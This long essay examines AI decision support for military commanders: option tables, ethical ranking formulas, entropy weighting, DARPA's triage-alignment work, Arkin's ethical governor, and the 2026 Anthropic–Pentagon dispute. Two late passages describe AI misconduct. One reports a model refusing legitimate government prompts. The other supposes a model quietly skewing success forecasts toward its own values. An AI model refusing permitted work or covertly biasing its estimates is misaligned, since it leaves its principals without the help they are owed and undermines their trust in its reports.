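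The questions aren't neutral either. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) observes that comparing a user's values with ethical opinion moves towards real moral content, even though the software presents the comparison neutrally. Asking users whether they know their value is uncommon puts pressure on them to conform. If the software had learned what was common from the soldiers on the ground at My Lai, it would have warned Hugh Thompson that his values were uncommon. Lara and Deckers also admit that better reasoning may not move someone who doesn't want to act on it, though they hope good arguments will sometimes change feelings.

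### What a full display would look like

The earlier table for the air-defence post had three figures for each option. The version below adds the uncertainty, the people at risk, other harm, gaps in knowledge and the strongest objection to each option. Option A is a large bomb, B is a smaller bomb that soldiers guide from nearby, and C is a night raid. The added details, like the original figures, are invented.

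| | A: large bomb | B: smaller guided bomb | C: night raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% (range 85–95%) | 75% (range 60–85%) | 40% (range 25–60%) |
| Civilian deaths | 12 on average: a 70% chance of none, a 30% chance of about 40 | 3 on average, probably 0 to 8 | None expected |
| Deaths among own troops | None expected | 1 on average, probably 0 to 3 | 3 on average, probably 0 to 8 |
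| Other harm | Six homes destroyed; many injuries if the basement is full | Two homes damaged | None expected |
| People at risk | Families who may be sheltering in a basement next door | Residents of two houses; the soldiers guiding the bomb | The raiding party |
| If the plan fails | Aircrew face the post tomorrow | Aircrew face the post tomorrow | Aircrew face the post tomorrow |
| Not known | Whether anyone is in the basement | Whether the residents have left | How many guards the post has |
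| Strongest objection | It may kill 40 people whom either of the other plans would spare | It probably kills civilians, and one time in four the post survives anyway | It sends soldiers to die in a raid that will probably fail |

The civilian-deaths row changes the decision most, because a 30% chance of 40 deaths gives the commander a reason to find out who is in the basement. Suppose a drone could check in 40 minutes. If the basement is empty, as is more likely, A has the best chance of success and nobody expects it to kill civilians or soldiers, though it would still destroy six homes. If the basement is full, the commander can expect A to kill 40 civilians and can compare B with C. The legal duty to take feasible precautions may require the check anyway.

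The last row requires an argument against every plan, including the one the staff prefers. It works only if the objections are equally strong. Whoever writes them could describe the soldiers vividly in the case against C and use dry, bureaucratic language in the case against A. One safeguard would be to have a different person, or a separately built system, write each objection on behalf of the people that plan would harm.

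The table doesn't add the rows together, because a total would require setting how much a soldier's life counts relative to a civilian's. Supporters of numerical weighting want to state that ratio openly, while supporters of the trade-off view think the commander should consider the question anew each time.

### Who chooses the options

Leaving out the ranking does not make the table neutral. French and Lindsay acknowledge that programmers would have to decide how the generator balances tactical, operational and strategic objectives before it produces "viable" options. Suppose the programmers exclude every plan with less than a 50% chance of success. The commander would not see C, and so would never learn that one plan would probably have spared every civilian. B would then look like the most humane option instead of the compromise.

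Who builds the assistant also matters. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with an AI assistant. They concluded that an assistant built by the US Defense Department might suggest different plans from one built elsewhere. Because the best-funded agencies will probably build the best systems, the military's influence in a crisis could grow without anyone deciding that it should.

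Supporters of the trade-off view can reply that every staff selects options, and that a ranked list starts with a selection too. Selecting the options influences the commander, and ranking them adds a second influence. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers ranking, but it doesn't remove the influence of the selection. To reduce that influence, the display could list the discarded plans with the reason for dropping each one, and let the commander restore any of them. It could also include the best plan for each value at stake, such as the one with the fewest civilian deaths and the one most likely to succeed.

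Robinson would go further and build two or three assistants on different ethical foundations, so that their disagreements expose hidden assumptions. This could help reveal biases in values but would do less for errors in data, because the assistants could all read the same outdated record.

Robinson also considers leaders who enter false values to get the answer they want, and replies that these leaders trap themselves because others can see the stated values and hold them to account. That argument holds for a public policy debate, but war plans are secret, so the only people who see the stated values may be the ones who made them up.

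### Weak options and the killing of Soleimani

An adviser that must always offer several options has a reason to pad the list, and human staffs did this long before AI. In January 2020, for example, President Trump ordered the strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. According to an official cited in The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020), the strike was one of several options on a briefing slide, and Trump's choice came as a surprise. The New York Times, in a report republished by Firstpost, said that Pentagon officials had often given presidents improbable options to make the others look more acceptable.

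NBC News's sources, however, said that Mark Esper, then the defense secretary, presented the pros and cons of killing Soleimani but made clear that he favoured it. Military leaders later showed Trump casualty estimates for each option. The estimates indicated that a late-night strike at Baghdad's airport would put fewer lives at risk than the alternatives.

These accounts rest on anonymous officials, some of whom had reason to distance themselves from the decision. In either version, Trump received roughly what the trade-off view recommends, but the presentation could still have steered him. Officials may have included the option as padding, and he chose it anyway, or Esper may have been pushing for it, in which case the balanced list came with a recommendation. A low casualty estimate for the strike itself also gave little indication of how many people might die if Iran retaliated.

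*Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (CNAS, 2020) suggests that officials may have hoped the extreme option would push Trump towards a middle course. The Brookings version of the commentary proposes six criteria for any serious process to consider force, starting with legality and a fit with the country's broadest strategic aims. An option generator could apply tests like these before it displays any options. A simpler test is whether the staff would be content to carry the option out, which should keep decoys from reaching the leader.

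Sometimes only one plan will pass the filter, and French and Lindsay's rule would then require the software to invent a second. Under a better rule, the software would show the one plan that passed beside the option to wait or do nothing, and explain why the others failed. Waiting is nearly always possible, and it too has drawbacks and victims, so it should have a full column.

An earlier decision by Trump shows why the human cost should appear at the start. In June 2019, officers asked him for final approval to strike three sites in Iran. According to Fortune (2019), Trump recalled asking one last question, how many people would be killed. He then called off the strike. If his account is accurate, he learned the figure that changed his mind only because he asked for it.

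### When there is no time

French and Lindsay limit the comparison of pros and cons to cases "where time permits", and at Haditha it did not. Less than 30 seconds passed between the moment Wuterich saw the men and the first shot, so he could have taken in at most one fact and one rule from software.

Even with more time, leaders may not decide quickly. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts an assistant that could suggest military plans and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked, and also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the delay could be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions, but they warn that a group under pressure may simply go along with the assistant, which one participant compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

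Robinson's reply to the problem of time is the best one: weigh the ethics before the emergency. The paper opens with a fictional incident set in 2031. Bright lights from fishing boats blind a US destroyer's bridge crew at night, and the ship's drones stop transmitting. The captain turns on the automated defences, which kill 753 people within minutes. A table of options would have been useless by then, but it could have helped weeks earlier, when senior officers were deciding what those defences would be allowed to do near fishing grounds.

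Advance work is harder in a fast air campaign, where the targets keep changing. If a commander spent ten minutes on a full display for each of the thousand targets struck on the first day of the Iran war, reading them would take almost seven days. Most targets would therefore get a short display, and somebody would have to choose the few that get a full one. Expected civilian deaths are the obvious criterion, but the record on the Minab school was so outdated that the school probably would not have qualified.

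## The case for ranking options on ethical criteria

A commander who has no time to read a thousand full displays needs some way to decide which to read first. Supporters of ethical ranking want to order them by moral stakes instead of by time to strike or fuel. They argue that people weigh options badly under stress, and that writing the weights down lets others inspect and correct them before the fighting starts.

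Leaders also ask for recommendations. US Army staffs already compare plans in a decision matrix and tell the commander which one they favour. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) traces the wish for clarity back to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. The oracle said he would destroy a great empire, and he attacked and destroyed his own. Unlike the oracle's answer, a score comes with arithmetic that someone can check.

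### Judgment under stress

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Although they had received ethics training, 28% of the soldiers and 31% of the marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to. Arkin concludes that machines without fear or anger could eventually behave better than people.

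The survey covers troops in the field, not the officers who choose between plans. Much of it also concerns misconduct, such as kicking a prisoner, that a ranked list would not fix because lack of advice is not the cause. The better argument for ranking is the finding that some troops didn't know how to respond.

Arkin also blames "scenario fulfillment" for part of the *Vincennes* disaster. Under stress, people fit new information to what they already believe, and the ship's crew believed they were under attack. French and Lindsay use the same disaster as an example of people trusting a machine too much. Both explanations could be true, which complicates the design of a ranking system. A ranking that updates as data arrive could correct a crew's false belief or reinforce it.

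Interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers indicated that commanders rely on professional judgment, discretion and intuition for key planning decisions. The philosopher Karina Vold, who draws on these interviews in her 2025 article on AI and the decision to go to war, regards intuition as unavoidable and often good, but vulnerable to bias and fatigue. Guidance in a US Army handbook allows commanders who are very short of time to have their staff develop a single plan, which they often choose by intuition.

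Vold suggests that software could compare and rank many plans, taking into account terrain, weather, the forces on both sides and possible harm to civilians. The commander would treat the ranking as one more piece of evidence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce this as the optimistic view in a collection that also includes warnings about moral decline. Vold leaves readers to decide whether the benefits outweigh risks such as automation bias and moral deskilling. Any ranking must weigh harm to civilians against factors such as terrain, and Vold does not settle how much each should count.

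### Values from people, forecasts from machines

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, want the commander to state in numbers how much each possible result of a decision is worth. All three were US Air Force officers. They divide a decision into four steps: list the options, list the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. Software would do most of the first three steps. Only people would do the fourth, because it assigns a value to both life and a military objective.

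DeWees and colleagues give the example of a commander who assigns 1,000 points to sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. By those numbers, sinking one carrier with no losses is as good as sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If the commander clearly prefers one of those results, the points need adjusting. They would have software put many such choices to commanders until the points match what the commanders value.

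Commanders could do this work before a battle, when there is time to argue about it. Subordinates who lost contact could then act on the commander's real priorities, and a written record would show what those priorities were. The article also warns that machines could hide the trade-offs built into their value models, and gives this as a reason to write the values down.

However, people are not always calm when they set a number in advance. The explicit Israeli order that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike dated from the first day of the war in Gaza. Software may also be worse at forecasting than the division of labour requires. Probasco and colleagues report that researchers have adequately validated few models of tactics or operations, apart from physics-based ones. DeWees and colleagues admit that the technology needs much more development.

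### The price of a civilian death

Suppose the software scores the three plans for the air-defence post like this:

Score = 100 × chance of success − c × expected civilian deaths − 5 × expected deaths among own troops

Certain success is worth 100 points, each soldier's death subtracts 5, and each civilian's death subtracts c. Option A, the large bomb, scores 90 − 12c. Option B, the smaller guided bomb, scores 70 − 3c. Option C, the night raid, scores 25 whatever c is, because nobody expects it to kill civilians.

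| Points lost per civilian death (c) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 67 | 25 | A, B, C |
| 5 | 30 | 55 | 25 | B, A, C |
| 20 | −150 | 10 | 25 | C, B, A |

Option A ranks first if c is below about 2.2, B if it is between 2.2 and 15, and C if it is above 15. The facts about the strike are the same in every row. A commander who sees only "1. B, 2. A, 3. C" can't tell that the order depends on the value placed on civilian life, or what that value is.

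The carrier test expresses that trade-off as a question people can answer. At c = 5, destroying the post for certain is worth 20 civilian deaths. A ranks first only for someone who would accept more than 45 civilian deaths to destroy the post, and C only for someone who would accept fewer than about 7. Many officers would hesitate to endorse either judgment, but they act on one of them when they follow the list.

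Even if all lives count equally, the commander still has to decide how much the post matters. If a soldier's death also subtracts c points, A ranks first when success is worth more than about 53 lives, and C ranks first when it is worth fewer than about 3.

The formula also has the same gaps as the original three-column table, since it uses average deaths and ignores injuries and ruined homes.

### Weights from entropy

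Some researchers would rather calculate the weights for ethical measures than ask people to set them. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want commanders to be able to test plans in huge numbers of simulated situations, too many for a person to judge the ethics of each one. In their design, people choose the ethical measures, the software weights them automatically, and people then pick from the few remaining plans.

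The main method calculates a weight for each measure, such as civilian deaths. The software runs each plan through many situations and calculates the variance of its results on that measure, which shows how widely they spread. It divides each plan's variance by the total for all plans to get that plan's share, p, and calculates the entropy of those shares, E = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is zero if one plan accounts for all the variance, and highest if every plan has an equal share. The measure's weight is its entropy divided by the sum of the entropies of all the measures.

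The paper's worked example compares two kinds of situation where an autonomous weapon might operate on two measures, protection of friendly forces and proportionality. The variances for force protection are 7.0 and 2.5, which give shares of 0.74 and 0.26. The variances for proportionality are 1.0 and 4.0, which give shares of 0.2 and 0.8. Force protection receives 54% of the weight and proportionality 46%. The first situation averages 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. The first situation therefore ranks higher, with a weighted score of 9.94 against 8.92.

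In a second method, an expert predicts the shares, and whichever measure departs further from the prediction gets more weight. Proportionality then gets 93% of the weight, and the second situation wins by 9.86 to 4.77. Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgment matters. But the expert forecast how the results would vary and was never asked how much proportionality ought to count. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality perfectly and been slightly wrong about force protection, proportionality would have received no weight.

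The main formula also contradicts the paper's reasoning. Akay and colleagues say that a measure with similar variance under every plan gives a commander little information and should count for less. But equal variances produce the highest possible entropy, so the formula gives that measure the most weight.

The air-defence strike shows how badly the formula can fail. Under plan A, civilian deaths are either 0 or about 40, which gives a variance of 336. The variance might be about 4 under B, and it is zero under C. Plan A has nearly all of the variance, so the entropy is tiny. With plausible variances for soldiers' deaths (0, 1 and 4), civilian deaths get about 4% of the weight, soldiers' deaths 31% and success 65%. Civilian deaths get so little weight because plan A might kill 40 people in a basement, the same risk that makes the decision hard.

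An older form of entropy weighting uses each plan's average result and gives more weight to measures on which the plans differ more. With the original figures of 12, 3 and 0 civilian deaths, civilian deaths get about 50% of the weight. If the figures were 12, 11 and 10 and nothing else changed, that weight would fall to about 0.5% and soldiers' deaths would get 91%, even though nobody had decided that civilians matter less.

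There is some sense in this, because a measure on which all plans tie can't help anyone choose. But a weighted sum already handles ties because equal penalties cancel out. Reducing the weight as well discounts the same similarity twice, so the two people who would die under the first plan but not the third barely affect the score. Akay and colleagues' formula would treat this near-tie quite differently, giving civilian deaths at least a third of the weight if the variances were equal. Both methods measure patterns in the numbers, not how much a life is worth.

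Akay and colleagues partly anticipate this. They assume that decision-makers have already approved the scale for each measure, with larger ranges for more important values. That could work, but the moral judgment would then be in the scales, and a commander who looked only at the weights would miss it. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire. In that case, no commander would choose from the remaining plans.

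### Copying a trusted person

The In the Moment programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tries to match software's decisions to those of people whose judgment others trust. DARPA (2022) described the programme's focus as decisions that have no single right answer and on which experienced leaders might reasonably differ. Most of the work so far concerns battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first.

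Researchers first question a person to measure traits that affect such choices. A language model then rates how strongly each option expresses each trait, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to that person's profile, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the companies building the software. The same calculation could order all the options by closeness, showing a commander how a particular general would rank A, B and C.

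In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment. The thief's injuries are worse, and the unadjusted model treats the thief first. When a trait called "moral desert" is set high, the model treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants trusted software more when its choices resembled their own, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.22. When they had to hand decisions to one of two systems, they chose the one matched to them over the unmatched one 85% of the time. Two of the researchers work for Kitware.

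People preferred software that agreed with them, but that doesn't show that the software chose well. One of the traits was how far a person favours patients from their own unit. A medic with that bias would presumably like software that shared it, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treated first. A ranking matched to a respected officer who tends to disagree with a commander would be more useful to that commander than one matched to their own profile, which would mostly repeat what they already thought.

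The programme's goal also goes beyond advice. DARPA (2024) described algorithms that people would trust to make decisions independently. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity and to delegation without human supervision. McVay and colleagues' questions for future research include how to help leaders understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

### Acts that no score should allow

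A weighted sum can rank any option first if its benefit is large enough. For example, the staff might add option D, which is to seize the family of the post's commander and threaten to kill them unless the crew leaves. If D had a 95% chance of success and no expected deaths, it would score 95 and come first at every value of c, even though taking hostages is a war crime.

A penalty of 50 points for hostage-taking would push D down the list at c = 5. But if higher stakes made success worth 1,000 points, D would return to first place. People who believe in rights would say that no penalty, whatever its size, would fix this, because the hostages have a claim not to be used in this way that a more valuable target doesn't weaken.

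Supporters of ranking can reply that forbidden options should be removed before any are scored. Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's controls and its weapons, works in roughly this way. It first checks the proposed strike against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the strike if it breaks any of them. It then blocks the strike unless the mission's orders require it. If the strike passes both checks, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm.

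In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but would probably kill whoever was in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

It did so because a table matched the target's importance, from 1 to 5, with the level of collateral damage the drone was allowed to cause. The numbers were hypothetical, but a real system would need real ones, and they would set, in large steps, how much civilian harm is acceptable for each level of target importance. Hard limits work for hostages and hospitals, but they can't replace the weighing that proportionality requires, because that rule is itself a comparison.

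The governor also has to identify potential targets correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that even people struggle to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniforms. A ban on attacking schools would not have protected the one in Minab while the database listed it as a military site. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) raises the separate problem that governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system's behaviour departs from the acceptable. That total could show a commander that a thousand strikes, each within the limit, had together killed far more civilians than anyone would have approved.

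Arkin also designed a tool for the people who send such robots into action, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009). It explains each order to use lethal force and makes the operator accept each one separately. It can also show similar past missions and what expert ethicists thought of them. The operator then has an ethical verdict from people who had time to think, and can read their reasons. Their verdict only helps if the past mission really resembles the new one.

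Only a person could override a prohibition, and only after a warning and in the face of imminent catastrophe. Arkin and colleagues take this from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". A single net score gives the impression that overridden rights no longer stand. B's 55 points at c = 5 already include a deduction for three dead civilians, and a commander who sees only the total could easily forget them. The list should show those deaths beside the score, even for the top-ranked plan.

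### Showing the weights

Printing the trade-offs is a simple answer to the objection that a ranking hides them. The air-defence list could show that B ranks first for anyone who would accept between about 7 and 45 civilian deaths to destroy the post, with A first above that range and C first below it. It should also show that a soldier's death deducts 5 points, because changing that figure moves both boundaries. The commander would then need to judge only which range seems right, without settling on an exact figure. Since B ranks first across a wide range, two officers with quite different values could still agree on it.

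The forecasts need ranges too. In the fuller table, B's chance of success could be as low as 60% and C's as high as 60%. At c = 5, B would score 40 and C 45. A would stay behind B even if A's chance of success were at the top of its range and B's at the bottom. A commander undecided between B and C should therefore ask for better intelligence on the raid and also think harder about values.

Scoring can also put a value on waiting for the drone to check the basement. There is a 70% chance that it will find nobody there, in which case A will score 90. Otherwise the commander can choose B, which scores 55. If the post stays where it is and does no harm in the meantime, waiting scores 79.5 on average, compared with 55 for choosing B immediately, so "check first" belongs at the top of the list.

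This is straightforward when only one weight is unknown. A real decision might involve injuries, homes, a water supply, the risk of retaliation and the safety of an ally, each with its own weight and uncertain forecast. No screen can show every combination, so designers would have to choose which weights to vary and which to fix.

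## The case for leaving ethics to people

Some people think that if software has to leave something out, it should be the ethics. The system would report locations, timings and forecasts, and the commander would do the moral thinking with help from lawyers, chaplains and staff. A mild version could show expected civilian deaths without comment, while a stricter one could show only operational measures such as time and fuel.

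Some people who want AI decision support to leave out ethical considerations fear that moral advice from a machine would make officers worse at moral judgment. Others think a software company should not be the one giving it. There is also a practical worry that commanders would soon stop reading it.

### Judgment needs practice

Vallor (2013) warned in *The Future of Military Virtue* that automated warfare could cause moral deskilling across the military profession. She thinks the risk remains even with a human "on the loop", a supervisor who can step in and stop the machine.

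Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, apply this worry to software that gives advice in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. An officer who keeps deferring to software gets into the habit of deferring instead of developing this ability. The damage can therefore occur even when the software is right, because an officer who has accepted a hundred good recommendations may still make a bad decision when the network goes down.

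This is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements. They discuss Israel's targeting systems and decline to judge whether the officers who used them lost any skill. Withholding advice can also do harm. If a comment about a crowded basement would have led the commander to a plan that spared nine civilians, then nine people die because the system kept quiet for the sake of the commander's moral education. A supporter of silence would have to show that the commander's better judgment later saves more people than that, and nobody has the data to show it.

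Exercises are the obvious place to switch the advice off, because nobody dies in them. Ringquist and Thompson recommend training staffs both with and without AI, but they don't ask for AI to withhold advice in war. They think people who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence. They also compare good software to a trusted staff officer, and an officer who knew about the families in the basement and said nothing would soon lose that trust.

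*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues for relying on people for a different reason, that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and still miss a reason not to attack. George Orwell described such a reason from the Spanish Civil War, when he didn't shoot an enemy soldier in range because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands.

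No designer would have put trousers on a list of relevant factors. Language models weaken this argument, though, because they learn from huge amounts of text instead of working from such a list. That text may well include Orwell's essay, so a model might mention the trousers. A commander looking at a yellow box marked "combatant" can't see the man as Orwell could, so a system that leaves judgment to people has to show them the video.

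Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, replies to Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting people's characters. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the Journal of Military Ethics, also questions whether deskilling is the right concept, though it accepts that the underlying issue is critical. If Hovd is right, keeping ethical considerations off the screen would do little good, because a major with excellent judgment can't use it if the approval process allows 20 seconds and there is no lawyer to call.

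### Schwarz's objection to ethical technology

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, worries that talk of "responsible AI" turns attention to whether a system complies with the law and weakens ethical thinking about what the system does. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people, including those against whom force is used, and treating them as human beings instead of data points.

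In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she criticises the habit of treating ethics as an algorithmic puzzle, which she finds in trolley problems and in philosophy based on expected utility. The habit suits armed forces that already think in terms of optimisation. Computer Weekly quotes her objecting to "quasi-moral discourse" about a weapon as if it were "something ethical". She has described the result as a moral vacuum. Once people attribute ethics to the technology, each of them can treat the harm as somebody else's responsibility, so nobody takes responsibility for it.

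Removing the ethics panel doesn't answer this objection, because the system still turns people into entries on a list, ranks them and speeds up the killing. Schwarz's argument, followed through, supports having no AI adviser on lethal force, or at least giving one a much smaller role. By her reasoning, the only advantage of an adviser that says nothing about ethics is that it doesn't make a strike look ethically approved.

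Her argument also applies to the trade-off table, which reduces the people near the air-defence post to the numbers 12, 3 and 0. A defender of the table can reply that armies reduced people to numbers long before AI, and that deleting the numbers wouldn't make leaders see those people as individuals. The number 12 is a very limited description of a dozen people, but without it the table would leave them out entirely.

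### Who should set the values

Governments answer to voters for the use of force, and commanders answer to governments and courts, but a software company answers mainly to its owners and customers. If the company trains its own moral views into a model that every command uses, it influences thousands of decisions, and voters cannot remove the company from that role. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that the companies' own employees write most of the documents that set out their models' values.

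This argument applies even if the company has good values. An officer who likes one vendor's concern for civilians should consider that the next contract could go to a vendor that cares only about winning.

The argument that elected governments should decide is about who chooses the software's moral content, and it doesn't follow that there should be none. Governments already write some of it, in rules of engagement and no-strike lists. A government could require software to show expected civilian deaths for every option and to flag any option above a limit that a minister has signed. It could also require the software to rank the options, or to leave ethics out. People who think elected governments should decide have no reason to assume that every government would leave it out.

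### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of authority went to court in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited some uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

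At a meeting in February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said vendors would never have a veto over the department. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had said the day before that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

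The Pentagon relied on two laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on each. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the designation under one law was illegal, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising it. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, which nobody disputed. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

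On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### Limits, refusals and comments

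The dispute was about limits on use, so neither ruling settles whether a military model may give moral advice. A vendor's values can affect a commander through more than such limits.

| | Example at the air-defence post | Can the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | The contract prohibits the software from firing without a person's decision | Yes, if a person decides |
| Refusal | The model declines to plan option A, the large bomb | Yes, but without the model's help |
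| Unrequested comment | The model plans option A and adds that 40 people may be sheltering next door | Yes |

Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. The district court found that the company could neither enforce them through the software nor see how the military was using it. A refusal by the model is closer to what the appeals judges feared. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. A comment from the model does not block any action, so it is hard to call it a veto.

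Some officials object to the policy preferences they see in a model, as well as to its limits and refusals. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained of a "different policy preference" "baked into the model through its constitution", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. The constitution is Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, Michael said soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection".

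A more serious worry is that a model's values could bias its answers without anyone noticing. A model with a strong aversion to civilian deaths might put an option's chance of success at 80% instead of 90% without explaining why. That risk is real, but it also applies to a model that never comments on ethics. Leaders can spot and overrule an open comment about civilian deaths much more easily than a forecast that is ten points too low.

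Judges raised the general problem at a hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, and it did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. Testers could look for such a bias by describing the same strike to a model twice, once with civilians nearby and once without, and checking whether its estimate of military success changes when it shouldn't.

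### Neutrality rules and moral commentary

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 requires "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts, in a section whose heading replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It also rules out models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers. Neither requirement prohibits moral commentary. A model's output could truthfully include that 40 people may be in the basement, and still include a plan for bombing the post, without violating either requirement.

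President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not apply to a targeting system.

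On a plain reading of the order, it matters a great deal whether the user can see a judgment. A commander who opens an ethics panel has asked for what it contains. A ranked list that secretly deducts 5 points for each dead civilian contains a judgment that the user neither requested nor can see, and so does a list that secretly deducts nothing. If such weights count as ideological, the order restricts a ranking with hidden weights more than an open comment. It is unclear whether they do, because the order was aimed at diversity programmes and similar causes, and concern for civilians is part of the law of war.

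Vendors may not read these texts so closely. A company that has seen a competitor lose its contracts in a public fight over ethics has a commercial reason to train its model not to raise ethical concerns, whether or not any rule requires it.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution discourages Claude from lecturing or moralising when nobody has asked. It also encourages Claude to point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while respecting the decision of the person in charge. On that basis, if a strike plan targets a building with families in the basement, Claude should mention them once, without lecturing. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the military has used a specialised version called Claude Gov. The public can't tell from the constitution how Claude Gov treats a strike plan.

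OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent. These values favour different answers on whether to give unrequested advice. A commander who asks only for the fastest strike option would probably still want to know about civilians, and honesty and harm minimisation both favour mentioning them. If the commander has told the model to leave civilian harm to the lawyers, the case for staying quiet is much stronger.

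Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec used to differ more in style. Before OpenAI revised the Model Spec, LawAI described the constitution as philosophical and compared the Model Spec to case law, because it paired principles with sample prompts and answers. Such examples help a military buyer, who can look up the nearest one and test the model against it. OpenAI made the revision on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which brings its approach closer to Anthropic's. Neither approach lets a commander predict precisely when the model will raise an ethical concern, so a military buyer should write its own test cases and put the expected answers in the contract.

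### Warnings that people stop reading

The practical argument for AI staying silent on ethics, that people often override warnings, has the best evidence, although much of it comes from hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed research on software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts, often with good reason. Senior commanders reportedly also overrode warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

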